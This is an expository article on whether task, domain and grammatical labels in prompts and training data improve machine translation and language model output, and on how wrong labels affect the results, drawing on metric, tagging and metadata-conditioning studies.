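# Task, domain and grammatical labels in language model prompts: whether they improve the output, and what wrong labels do

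## What a prompt label is and how its effect is measured

A prompt is the text a person gives a large language model, a program that generates text, to get an answer, a summary or a translation. Besides the request and the material to work on, many prompts include labels, which are short statements about the task, the kind of text, or the grammatical class of its words. Most controlled tests of these labels come from machine translation, because researchers there can compare the output with a human translation.

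A user who wants to translate the English sentence "The treaty created a new system of courts" into Chinese could write any of the prompts below. Their wording follows *How to Design Translation Prompts for ChatGPT* (Gao, Wang and Hou, 2023), with the languages and the domain filled in.

| Label | Prompt |
|---|---|
| None | Please provide the Chinese translation for this sentence: |
| Translation direction | This is an English to Chinese translation, please provide the Chinese translation for this sentence: |
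| Domain | Please provide the Chinese translation for this sentence taken from the legal domain: |
| Part-of-speech (POS) tags | This is an English to Chinese translation, please provide the Chinese translation for this sentence with the help of given POS tags: |

In the POS prompt, the user supplies the sentence after one marker and then a row of tags after another, here DET NOUN VERB DET ADJ NOUN ADP NOUN (determiner, noun, verb and so on). Gao and colleagues used Stanza, a program for grammatical analysis, to produce the tags.

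The difficult word is "system". Chinese has 体系, for an organised framework, and 系统, the more literal equivalent. *DMDTEval* (Man, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats 体系 as the right choice in a legal text. The domain label can settle the choice, whereas the tag NOUN and the translation direction cannot, because both words are Chinese nouns. But a capable model may work out that the text is legal from the words "treaty" and "courts" in the same sentence, in which case the domain label adds nothing, even though it is true and relevant.

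### Why a true label is not enough

Whether a true label improves the output and whether the model uses the label's content are separate questions. A user may care only about the first. But a better translation after adding "taken from the legal domain" does not show that the word "legal" caused the improvement, because the label also made the prompt longer and changed its phrasing.

Adding words to a prompt can improve a model's output even when the words add no information. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models each prompt twice in a row. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and fell significantly in none. They attribute this to the models reading from left to right, so they can use later words to interpret earlier ones only when the text is repeated. Padding the prompt with full stops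 to the same length did not help, so length alone was not the cause. The gains mostly vanished when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The direction prompt in the table names the target language twice, so repetition could contribute to any gain it shows.

*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) describes an older experiment that comes closer to testing labels. Models were asked whether one sentence follows from another, and the words placed between the two were varied. Some versions described the task properly, some described a different task ("is this a sports news?"), some inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes, and some added no words. After training on a few examples, models did about as well with the bonito flakes as with the true instructions, and far worse with no added words. Anyone who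 had compared only the true instructions with the empty version would have credited the improvement to what the instructions said. These models are weak by present standards, and one of them, T0++, which its developers had trained on the widest range of instructions, did distinguish all the kinds of wording when it had no examples to learn from. The result therefore doesn't show what current models do with a label, but comparing a label only with no label could still mislead in the same way.

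The remedy is a control prompt that has the extra words without the true content. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, used random text of matched length to study how worked examples change a model's internal state. In Llama 3.3 70B, 79% of the change also appeared with random text, compared with only 14% in Granite 8B. Ovcharov concedes that random text is a crude control, since it differs from real examples in syntax, vocabulary and meaning, and he suggests wrong labels as a finer one. A false label such as "taken from the cookery domain" has the same grammar and position as the true one and nearly the same length, so only the content differs. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Making the Most of ChatGPT for Machine Translation*, tested wrong-domain prompts for this purpose by swapping the labels of news and biomedical sentences. Gao and colleagues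 also tested wrong domains, and both groups reported lower scores than with the right domain.

### Three conditions and three differences

The full design runs the same inputs through the same model with no label, with the correct label, and with a wrong label worded the same way as the correct one. Subtracting the results for each pair of conditions gives three differences.

Correct minus none is the practical gain: what a user gets by adding the true label. Correct minus wrong, the right–wrong difference, isolates the label's content, because the two prompts share everything else. Wrong minus none is the cost (or, awkwardly, the benefit) of adding a false label to a prompt that had none. The practical gain is always the sum of the other two:

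(correct − none) = (correct − wrong) + (wrong − none)

Suppose that a set of legal sentences scores 30 points with the bare request, 32 with "taken from the legal domain" added, and 32 again when "cookery" replaces "legal". The right–wrong difference is zero, so the whole gain came from the prompt having more words, or different ones. The table shows this invented case alongside two others.

| Invented case | None | Correct | Wrong | Correct − none | Correct − wrong | Wrong − none |
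|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the added words matter | 30 | 32 | 32 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| The content matters and helps | 30 | 32 | 29 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| The model had already inferred the domain | 30 | 30 | 26 | 0 | +4 | −4 |

In the bottom row, the true label has no practical benefit, but a false one lowers the score by four points, so the model clearly responds to the label's content. A large difference between right and wrong labels is therefore not a reason to add labels, because it may come entirely from the harm done by the wrong ones.

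Wrong minus none also does not isolate the effect of the extra words, because it includes the effect of the false content. In the middle row, the added words might have contributed +1 and the false content −2, or +3 and −4, and the three scores are consistent with both. Separating the two effects requires another prompt with a neutral label, such as "taken from a document". The right–wrong difference probably also depends on how wrong the false label is, since "government" is nearly true of a sentence about a treaty, while "cookery" is absurd.

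### Scoring a translation

All of this arithmetic presupposes a score, and the usual scores measure different things.

BLEU is the oldest still in wide use. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced it in 2002 as a cheap stand-in for human judges. It counts how many of the output's single words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference translation. A word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so that an output consisting of "the" seven times scores 2/7, not 7/7, against "The cat is on the mat." If p₁ to p₄ are the resulting proportions over the whole test set, then

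BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where BP is a penalty for brevity: 1 if the output's length c exceeds the reference length r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Researchers now usually multiply the result by 100.

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one or more reference translations, so a good translation can score low if its wording differs. In the original tests of BLEU, a human translator scored only about 35 out of 100 against four references and about 26 against two. Gao and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score also depended on the number of references. With the bare prompt, its English–French translations of news scored 45.63 against one reference and 85.59 against ten. A label could therefore raise BLEU merely by moving the model's phrasing closer to that of one particular translator.

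chrF works in a similar way with sequences of characters, which gives partial credit when the output has the right word with a different ending. TER (translation edit rate) counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, so lower is better. Both, like BLEU, reward surface resemblance.

COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. It estimates quality from numerical representations of the source sentence, the output and a reference, so a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can score well, though the score still depends partly on the reference. Scores from the 2020 version typically lie between −1 and 1 and those from the 2022 version between 0 and 1, and papers often multiply either by 100. CometKiwi is a related model that compares the output with the source alone. A model judge is a general language model that a researcher prompts to grade a translation,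 with or without a reference. All three methods are meant to assess how well a translation keeps the meaning of the source.

None of these scoring methods is fully reliable. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that model judges were best at ranking whole translation systems, but chrF and two other older reference-based metrics agreed better with human raters on individual passages. They also found that automatic scorers can give high scores to fluent text that has little to do with the source. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that some translation systems have been tuned to the metrics later used to grade them, and concludes that human evaluation is still indispensable. Rigid scoring can also make a prompt's wording appear to have an effect when it has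 none. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and traced much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording to scoring methods that rejected correct answers in unexpected phrasing.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared metric scores with human judgements for 6,530 pairs of translation systems to find how large a score difference must be to be meaningful. Humans preferred the higher-scoring system about 70% of the time when the gap was 1.39 BLEU, and about 80% of the time when it was 2.34. For the 2022 version of COMET, on a 0–100 scale, the corresponding gaps were 0.35 and 0.56. BLEU was much better at comparing a system with a modified version of itself than at comparing unrelated systems. Comparing one model under two prompts seems closer to the first case, but the paper did not test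 prompts, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

When the label is false, a lower score is ambiguous in another way. Suppose the treaty sentence is labelled "computing" and its BLEU score drops. The model may have switched to 系统, the translation used in software manuals, or it may have added a remark about the odd label or left out a word. BLEU may fall in all of these cases, but the output has moved towards the wrong label only in the first.

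To see the shift in the output, one has to look at particular words. A suitable measure is Man and colleagues' disambiguation accuracy, the share m/n of the n ambiguous words in a test set that the model translates in the sense that fits the domain. In a science text, for example, "power" should be translated as 能量 (energy), not 权力 (authority). This measure is incomplete for a wrong-label test because it counts both omitted and misread words as errors. A more informative measure for that test is how often the output uses the sense that belongs to the false domain.

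### What "domain" means

*Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (Saunders, 2021) distinguishes three meanings of "domain". Topic is what a text is about, which shows mainly in its vocabulary. Genre is its function, register and style. A job advertisement and a product specification from one company may share a topic and many words but differ in genre. Provenance is where the text came from, such as a particular website, customer or dataset.

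The label "news" mixes topic, source and style. Saunders lists it among the topics, *Low-resource Machine Translation* (2024) gives "the news domain" as its example of a source, and most readers would also recognise news reporting as a style. *Defining Boundaries* (2024) observes that much translation research bases its domains on existing collections, such as film subtitles or TED talks, which fixes the genre and ignores the topic. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, defends source as the definition of domain that others can reproduce. That definition is sensible for choosing training data but less helpful for a prompt, where the model receives only the word "news", with no indication of whether it should affect terminology, tone or neither.

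Even the "correct" label may not be true of each sentence. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) points out that many sentences are neutral as to domain. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024), Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had annotators assign English sentences to one of eleven genres, with three people judging each. The majority choice matched the true source for 68% of single sentences and 81% of five-sentence passages. For example, all three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, although it came from fiction.

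When a sentence is domain-neutral, a correct domain label may tell the model little and a wrong one may do little harm. Some wrong labels are also partly true, since a newspaper report on a drug trial, for example, is news by genre and biomedical by topic. Both problems probably shrink the measured difference between correct and wrong labels, so a small difference does not prove that a model ignores domain labels.

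### Worked examples and small test sets

Many prompts also contain in-context examples, which are sample inputs and outputs that the user places before the real input. Five news sentences with their French translations show the model the translation direction, subject matter and expected style without naming them. A label may therefore repeat what the examples show, so a test of labels has to keep the examples identical across the three conditions.

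Chance also makes a label's effect hard to measure, especially on small test sets. Gao and colleagues averaged scores from three random samples of 50 sentence pairs each, because working through ChatGPT's web interface was slow. Peng and colleagues used test sets of 224 to 3,004 sentences. When Papineni and colleagues split a 500-sentence test into blocks of 25, the BLEU score of a single translator or system varied between blocks with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.9 points, which is as large as many of the gains reported for labels. Kocmi and colleagues also found that score differences were less stable on test sets with fewer than 500 segments.

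Using the same sentences in every condition makes differences between conditions much easier to detect, because a hard sentence lowers all the scores together. In the 2002 data, this method reliably distinguished two systems less than one BLEU point apart. Man and colleagues use a related check, the paired bootstrap, in which a program redraws the test set many times, with replacement, and records how often one prompt beats the other on the same redrawn sentences. The model's own randomness can also make two conditions differ, even when their prompts are identical. Researchers can address this by repeating the runs or, as Peng and colleagues do, by setting to zero the temperature, which controls how much the model varies its choice of words.

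## Translation systems trained on domain tags

Translation systems used labels before prompting existed. Around 2016, the leading systems were neural networks that could only translate, so if a user had told one in English that a sentence was medical, it would have translated that remark too. Researchers instead added a special token, or tag, to each source sentence in the training data to mark its domain. Because sentences with the medical tag were always paired with translations in medical wording, the model learned to use the tag to predict that wording. At test time, the user attached the same tag to a new sentence.

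The method came from work on politeness. English "you" can become the informal "du" or the polite "Sie" in German, and the English sentence often doesn't show which is right. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, marked film subtitles with a polite or informal token according to the German side of each pair. In a test on 2,000 sentences containing "you", the system produced 1,471 informal translations without tokens and 64 with the polite token on every sentence. BLEU was 20.7 without tokens, 23.9 when each sentence had the token matching its reference, and 17.9 when every sentence had the polite token.

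That 3.2-point gain is large because the token supplied information that the source sentence usually lacked, whereas a domain tag more often repeats information already clear from the words.

### Tagging six domains

In *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016) applied the method to English–French translation, with 4.3 million training pairs from six domains: information technology (IT), literature, medicine, news, parliamentary debates and tourism. They compared two ways of supplying the domain.

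In the token version, a tag follows the last word, so "Headache may be experienced" ends with an extra symbol for medicine. The network has to learn to use that one tag when it chooses French words. In the word-feature version, every word is tagged with the domain. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and Kobus and colleagues added numbers that encode the domain to each list. *Multi-Domain Neural Machine Translation* repeated the comparison in 2018 and found only modest differences between the two versions. It suggests that a tag placed before the sentence may lose influence when the sentence is long.

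The baseline was the same network trained on the same sentences without domain information. The table lists BLEU scores for the baseline and for both tagged versions when given the correct domain. It also shows how many BLEU points the word-feature version lost with the least and most harmful wrong domains.

| Test text | No domain | Token | Word feature | Least harmful wrong domain | Most harmful wrong domain |
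|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 53.81 | 53.76 | 54.56 | −10.25 (medical) | −14.18 (tourism) |
| Literature | 29.81 | 29.96 | 30.73 | −2.89 (news) | −5.96 (IT) |
| Medical | 41.83 | 42.02 | 42.51 | −4.74 (tourism) | −6.23 (literature) |
| News | 33.83 | 34.47 | 34.61 | −0.81 (parliamentary) | −3.36 (IT) |
| Parliamentary | 37.53 | 37.13 | 37.79 | −0.39 (news) | −4.14 (IT) |
| Tourism | 37.46 | 37.72 | 38.30 | −3.20 (literature) | −6.72 (IT) |

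The correct token helped in four domains and hurt slightly in two. The word feature helped in all six, but by less than one point in each. But some individual translations improved a great deal. For "All injections of Macugen will be administered by your doctor", the baseline's French translation put the injections on the doctor's agenda ("à l'ordre du jour"), while the word-feature version used "effectuées" ("carried out").

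Later experiments also found modest gains. In *Multi-Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation Through Multidimensional Tagging* (2021), removing the tags from a German–English system lowered its BLEU score on reviews by 2.10, but the human score fell only from 3.88 to 3.82. *Revisiting Multi-Domain Machine Translation* (Pham, Crego and Yvon, 2021) rebuilt both 2016 designs on a newer type of network, with six partly different domains. On average, weighted by each domain's share of the training data, the token added 0.5 BLEU and the word feature 0.3, but few of the gains in individual domains were statistically significant.

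### What wrong tags cost

The losses in the last two columns are much larger than the gains. IT text lost at least ten points under every wrong domain. It also had the highest starting score, but its worst loss was still the largest as a proportion of the starting score, at 26% compared with 19% for literature.

Swapping the labels of news and parliamentary text did little harm. News labelled as parliamentary scored 33.80, almost the same as the baseline's 33.83, so the false label removed the benefit of the true one but did no further damage. The news texts were commentary articles and the parliamentary texts were European Parliament debates. Both contain a lot of political argument, so a system that has learned the style of one will seldom translate the other badly.

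The loss under a wrong tag gives a rough idea of how much two domains differ in vocabulary and phrasing. It also depends on the direction of the mistake, so it isn't strictly a distance. IT text labelled medical lost 10.25 points, while medical text labelled IT lost 4.82. Perhaps IT text depends more on fixed translations of technical terms, which the wrong tag makes less likely.

Pham and colleagues measured the distance between their domains by training a classifier to tell each pair apart. On a scale where 2 means perfect separation, every pair scored between 1.90 and 1.99. They proposed that a good system should "deteriorate gracefully" when the tag is wrong, but both designs they tested clearly failed to do so. When they gave test sentences random tags, the token system lost 13.4 BLEU and the word-feature system lost 14.2.

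They also tested tags that mark no real difference by splitting the medical corpus at random, giving each part its own tag and retraining the systems. The token system's score on medical text stayed within 0.3 points of the original with either tag. A wrong tag does harm only to the extent that its training texts differ from the text being translated.

### Control against robustness

A tag passes through the whole of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence, and can colour its representation of every word. Schioppa, Sokolov and colleagues, in *Controlling Machine Translation for Multiple Attributes with Additive Interventions*, proposed adding the label afterwards. Rippeth and Post (2022), in *Additive Interventions Yield Robust Multi-Domain Machine Translation Models*, compared the two methods for domains. If x is the source sentence, t the label, E the encoder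 and D the decoder, which writes the translation, then the methods are

tag: translation = D(E(t followed by x))

added vector: translation = D(E(x) + V)

where V is a list of numbers learned for each domain, and the network adds the same V to the encoder's output at every word position.

Rippeth and Post used nearly the same English–French domains as Pham and colleagues, plus 229 million sentence pairs collected from the web. They then translated each test set under every label and with none. These are the BLEU scores for IT text:

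| Label on IT text | Tag | Added vector |
|---|---|---|
| IT (correct) | 46.5 | 44.7 |
| Talks | 39.9 | 44.8 |
| Medical | 37.2 | 44.7 |
| Law | 36.3 | 44.8 |
| None | 35.0 | 44.6 |
| Religion | 26.5 | 44.6 |
| Banking | 18.5 | 44.6 |
| News | 11.0 | 44.7 |

The COMET scores also show the damage. The tagged system scored 0.492 with the correct tag and −0.715 with the news tag, while the vector system stayed between 0.507 and 0.514 under all eight conditions.

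Tagging improved the score by 0.9 points, from 45.6 for a system trained on the same data without domain labels to 46.5 for the tagged system with the correct tag. The tagged system scored 35.0 without a tag, but this 11.5-point gap overstates the benefit of tagging. The web sentences were the only untagged ones in its training, so a missing tag acted as a label for web text. A prompted model has not been trained this way, so its no-label condition is a fairer baseline.

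The tagged system depended even more on the right tag when it was trained without the web data. On verses from the Koran, it scored 89.5 BLEU with the religion tag and at most 9.0 with any other, while the vector system scored about 89 throughout. Scores that high suggest memorisation. In one example from a related vector system, the output matches the reference word for word, including a bracketed gloss with no counterpart in the English source.

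Wrong tags also brought in material from the corpus they named. Given a verse with the IT tag, one tagged system wrote, in English, "You are about to translate the 'None 'COMMAND", and then referred to some rules for translating it. This looks like a note to software translators that was left in the training data. Rippeth and Post also found output with stray formatting codes that are common in the IT corpus.

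The vector system's scores were the same under every label because the label had hardly any effect. That probably makes it the better design for a service that cannot be sure of its labels. Rippeth and Post had expected the vectors to be harder to ignore than tags, but for domains the opposite seems to have happened. The system presumably recognised IT text from its words. The researchers had also blanked out the vector for 20% of training examples, but this does not seem to explain the robustness, because leaving out that step made no significant difference.

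If a false label does not change the translation, a true one is unlikely to change it much either. This is harmless if the domain is clear from the sentence, but otherwise it is a serious defect. Saunders describes a case in which two customers submit the same sentence but prefer different translations of a term. Only the label distinguishes the two requests, so a system that ignores it will give both customers the same translation.

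The other designs that Pham and colleagues tested show roughly the same trade-off. Retraining a separate copy of the network for each domain gave the best average, 1.6 BLEU above the baseline, but sending sentences to a randomly chosen copy lowered the score by 19.6 BLEU. Three of the designs used no domain label when translating, so random tags did not affect them, but none of the three beat the baseline's average.

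### Training with some labels withheld

*Investigating the potential of Sparse Mixtures-of-Experts for multi-domain neural machine translation* (Chirkova, Nikoulina and colleagues, 2024) shows that domain randomisation can reduce this trade-off. During training, each sentence from a known domain has a 50% chance of receiving a "generic" tag instead of its own. The system therefore sees plenty of legal text without the legal tag and has to learn to recognise it from the words.

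They tried this on several German–English systems. In one large network, film subtitles scored 30.8 BLEU with the correct tag and 25.6 with the legal tag. After randomisation the scores were 31.2 and 29.5, so the gap shrank from 5.2 points to 1.7. The average score with correct tags across the five domains tested hardly changed (42.2 before, 42.3 after). Mislabelling subtitles as TED talks, which are also spoken language, lowered the score least both before and after randomisation.

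Randomisation also reduced the tag's influence on the output, so some of the trade-off remained. The loss was small, because the words of the sentence gave the network much the same information as the tag.

Sennrich and colleagues had used a similar precaution in 2016, leaving the politeness token off half of the labelled training sentences, and the token still controlled the output almost completely. This is probably because an English "you" seldom shows whether the German should be polite, so the system had to rely on the token. If so, leaving out labels in training weakens their effect mainly when the input supplies the same information. The system could also override the token when the input was clear enough. For example, it translated "You foolish boy" with the informal pronoun even when given the polite token.

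### A tag has no meaning of its own

Researchers have continued to use tags since general language models appeared. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami uses tags for in-domain and out-of-domain text in systems that estimate translation quality. In *Optimal Corpus Aware Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Liao, Shen and Yang (2025) gave each training corpus its own tag. On an English–Chinese news test, one model scored 42.5 chrF with the tag for a news commentary corpus and 33.9 with the tag for sentences mined from Wikipedia. A version trained without tags scored 40.2.

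In the English–German experiment, the websites behind a large web corpus had separate tags. One site's pages contained many sentences paired with the wrong translation. With that site's tag, the model scored 10.9 on news, compared with 42.3 with the news-commentary tag. The model had learned to reproduce the faults of a corpus as well as its style.

Liao and colleagues then adjusted only the 512 numbers that represent the news-commentary tag in the English–Chinese model, leaving the roughly 69 million others unchanged. This raised the score on the news test from 42.5 to 44.0, so the best label for that test was a list of numbers that corresponded to no word and no single corpus.

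A tag's name matters only to the researcher. If Kobus and colleagues had swapped the symbols for medicine and tourism before training, the system would have worked just as well. A tag represents whatever distinguished its training sentences from the others, which may be terminology, tone, bad alignment or stray formatting codes. Such a system also cannot use a tag it was not trained on. To add news as a seventh domain, Pham and colleagues had to train their systems further on news text.

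A prompted model processes "taken from the medical domain" as ordinary language. It usually hasn't been trained to associate this exact phrase with one collection of translations, so it relies on what it has learned about the word "medical" from text of every kind. It can therefore respond to a label it wasn't specifically trained to handle, such as "veterinary pharmacology", but its training has also done much less to make its wording depend on the label. Losses of ten points or more in tagged systems are thus a poor guide to how much harm a false label does in a prompt.

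## How a label can change what a general language model writes

A general language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. That text includes contracts, recipes and forum posts, often without labels, so a model that predicts well has to infer the kind of text from the words so far. A label may help it do so.

One account of this treats the model as if it were averaging over the possible kinds of text. If x is the input, y a possible output and z a kind of text, then

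p(y | x, label) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z | x, label)

where the sum runs over all the kinds z. Here p(y | x, z) is the probability of the output if the text is of kind z, and p(z | x, label) is the probability that the text is of that kind, given the input and the label. For the sentence about the treaty, z could be law or information technology (IT), and y a translation with 体系 or one with 系统.

The label affects only p(z | x, label), the weight given to each kind of text. It does not change what the model has learned about each kind, so "legal" can favour a legal term only if the model has already learned it. The formula describes only the model's output, and the model need not contain a list of domains.

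### From worked examples to labels

The account began as an explanation of why a model trained only to continue text can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. According to a survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to explain this as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In Bayesian inference, each hypothesis gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the evidence.

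In their theory, every training document has a hidden "concept". A Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then stops after "Marie Curie was" is unlike a normal biography because it jumps from person to person. But each line fits the biography concept, so a model that has inferred it will continue with "Polish".

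The proof follows what happens to a rival concept as examples accumulate. After n examples, the rival's weight relative to the true concept has been multiplied by exp(n × r), where r is the average, per example, of the logarithm of

(probability of the prompt under the rival) / (probability of the prompt under the true concept).

If r settles at a negative value, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially towards zero. Xie and colleagues proved that this happens when the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins between examples. The model's most likely answer then approaches the best possible one as n grows without limit. When two concepts are too alike to separate this way, under some further conditions the remaining error still falls as the examples get longer.

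The assumptions are strong. The model must have learned the distribution of its training text exactly, and the concept behind the prompt must be among those that generated that text. Each document must also come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a word from each. Real documents are not written this way. In experiments on artificial data with five concepts, small networks learned from examples as predicted. They failed when the training data had only one concept or when the prompt used a concept absent from training.

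None of this concerns labels directly, but it can be extended to them by treating "taken from the legal domain" as more text that is likelier to precede legal material than a software manual. The theorem's guarantee does not carry over, because it depends on an unlimited supply of examples and a label is a single piece of evidence.

### An illustration with two domains

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that a text can only be law or IT, that the two are equally likely beforehand, and that a label is nine times likelier to appear with its own domain than with the other. If the label and the text are independent evidence about the domain, the odds multiply:

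odds of law = prior odds × odds from the text × odds from the label

The prior odds are 1, so if the text favours law by 19 to 1, the model without a label gives law a probability of 19/20, or 95%. A false "IT" label divides the odds by nine, to 19 to 9, which lowers the probability of law to 68%. If the text favours law by only 2 to 1, the same label changes the odds to 2 to 9, and the probability of law falls to 18%.

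| Odds of law from the text | No label | True label ("law") | False label ("IT") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 95% | 18% |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 99% | 68% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.1% |

A label should therefore matter most when the input is short or ambiguous. Suppose each word of a sentence independently favours law by 3 to 2. After one word, a false label cuts the probability of law from 60% to 14%. After ten words it cuts it from 98% to 86%, and after twenty the probability stays above 99% even with the false label. Words in a real sentence provide overlapping evidence, so it would build up more slowly.

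The table also shows that when the text already favours the right domain, a false label lowers that domain's probability more than a true label raises it. At 19 to 1, the true label adds about 4 percentage points and the false one takes away 27. If a model infers the domain well from the text, we would therefore expect a large difference between true and false labels, but only a small gain from adding a true label. True labels help most when the text is misleading. If a legal text favours IT by 3 to 1, the true label raises the probability of law from 25% to 75%.

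A change in these probabilities does not always change the output. Suppose that legal translations use 体系 for "system" 90% of the time and IT translations 10% of the time. With the false label, the probability of 体系 is 64% in the 19-to-1 case and 25% in the 2-to-1 case. At temperature zero, when the model always picks the most likely word, the translation stays right in the 19-to-1 case and becomes wrong in the 2-to-1 case. A test that scores only the finished translations would miss the label's effect in the 19-to-1 case.

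### Where a model could learn what labels mean

The ratio of nine represents the model's learned estimate of how reliably labels match their text. A general model could learn this from the titles and headings at the top of documents. Web addresses would also help, but developers usually discard them before training.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on 140 GB of text. Every training sequence began with a "control code" that stated its source, following the domain tags of Kobus and colleagues. The codes changed how the model continued the same opening. After "A knife", the model wrote about a scream and a weeping spider when given the code "Horror". With "Reviews", it wrote "is a tool and this one does the job well" and gave a rating of 4.0. Other codes made the model perform tasks such as translation.

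Many of CTRL's training documents began with their full web address. Addresses contain ordinary words and dates, so a user could make up a new one and the model would write a matching article. Keskar and colleagues also used the model to estimate which source a text most probably came from, a calculation close to p(z | x) in the averaging account. The paper's examples are individual samples, so they do not show how often a code worked.

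In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's site name in front of it for the first 90% of training. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged 56.7% on ten question-answering tests. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well.

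They then added addresses to the test questions. With one invented to suit each test, such as the address of an imaginary quiz site, the average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, whereas the standard model went from 55.7% to 55.8%. These prompts contained five worked examples, which may already have made most of what the address could add redundant. Without examples, the effects on the model trained with addresses were larger:

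| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| Factmonster (a trivia site) | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
| 4chan (a forum known for offensive posts) | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |

This resembles the three-condition design, although neither address is strictly true of the questions. On CommonsenseQA, almost all of the 7.3-point gap between the two sites comes from the gain with Factmonster. The 1.1-point loss with 4chan could be due to chance, since each test had 1,000 questions and there was only one training run.

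Models also learn something about web addresses from standard training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues found that when the standard model wrote freely, starting from Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic, though the effect was larger for the model trained with addresses.

Replacing each site name with a random string gave the same average of 56.7%, so the faster training did not depend on what the addresses meant. It was apparently enough for the model to know which documents belonged together. Steering with an invented address, however, presumably does depend on the meaning of its words.

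### When labels in training fail to help

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label in a model of similar size. Full web addresses sped up training, but the benefit appeared only when test prompts contained five examples. Topic and format labels, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", did not speed it up. The researchers also failed to reproduce the gain from the 90%-then-10% recipe, possibly because they used different data and tests.

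A label that does not speed up training can still affect the output. When they chose a topic and format to suit each test, the average score of the model trained on those labels rose from 46.7% to 47.5%. They also amplified the label's effect with the formula

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

which they applied to every candidate for the next word. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary effect of the label, and a higher value in effect counts the label's evidence more than once. GPT-4o graded the model's continuations of health and history prompts out of 10. The correct label alone made little difference (8.01 to 8.26 for health, 5.35 to 5.23 for history), but with γ at 1.5 the grades rose to 9.07 and 7.15.

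In one of their examples, they gave the model the plainly wrong topic label "Fashion & Beauty" and the opening "Julius Caesar was assassinated because". At γ = 1, the model wrote that the assassins feared a threat to their power, before turning to Roman tunics. At γ = 2 the reason became "his taste in makeup", and at γ = 4 it became too much jewellery. This fits the averaging account, in which a wrong label has more influence where the preceding words leave the continuation open. However, this is a single prompt, and the model was small.

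The level of detail seems to matter too. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed list of 24 topics and 24 formats with free-form descriptions written by another language model. A model trained with these descriptions reached the standard model's final score after 80 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

Training a model with labels can also make it worse at handling prompts without them. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. Half of the training strings came with labels that revealed some or all of the choices. They then gave the models the start of a string without a label and counted how often the models finished it grammatically.

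| Choices revealed by the labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 25 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a version of the averaging formula. A model given no label j at test time must compute p(y | x) by averaging p(y | x, j) over p(j | x). Training with labels gives it good practice at computing p(y | x, j), but less at inferring j from the text. Given only five symbols, models trained on three or five choices recognised the grammar at about chance level.

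Fan, Hashemi and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since the topic was easier to identify from the internal states of models trained with labels. But they took those states after up to 100 tokens, and in the grammar study most of the gap had closed by then. On short inputs, the drawback resembles a tagged translation system's dependence on its tag.

### Traces of the task inside the model

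If a model does something like this averaging, its internal states might show the weights. At each word, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A task vector is a direction in the space of possible hidden states that corresponds to one task.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the weights in small networks for which they could calculate the right answer. In one experiment, each sequence came from one of three loaded dice and the network had to predict the next roll. The hidden state was approximately

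average state + Σ (weight of die k × task vector of die k) + a term for the latest roll

and the weights closely tracked the true Bayesian probability of each die. When the researchers overwrote the weights with arbitrary ones, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice, so the weights were at least partly a cause of the output.

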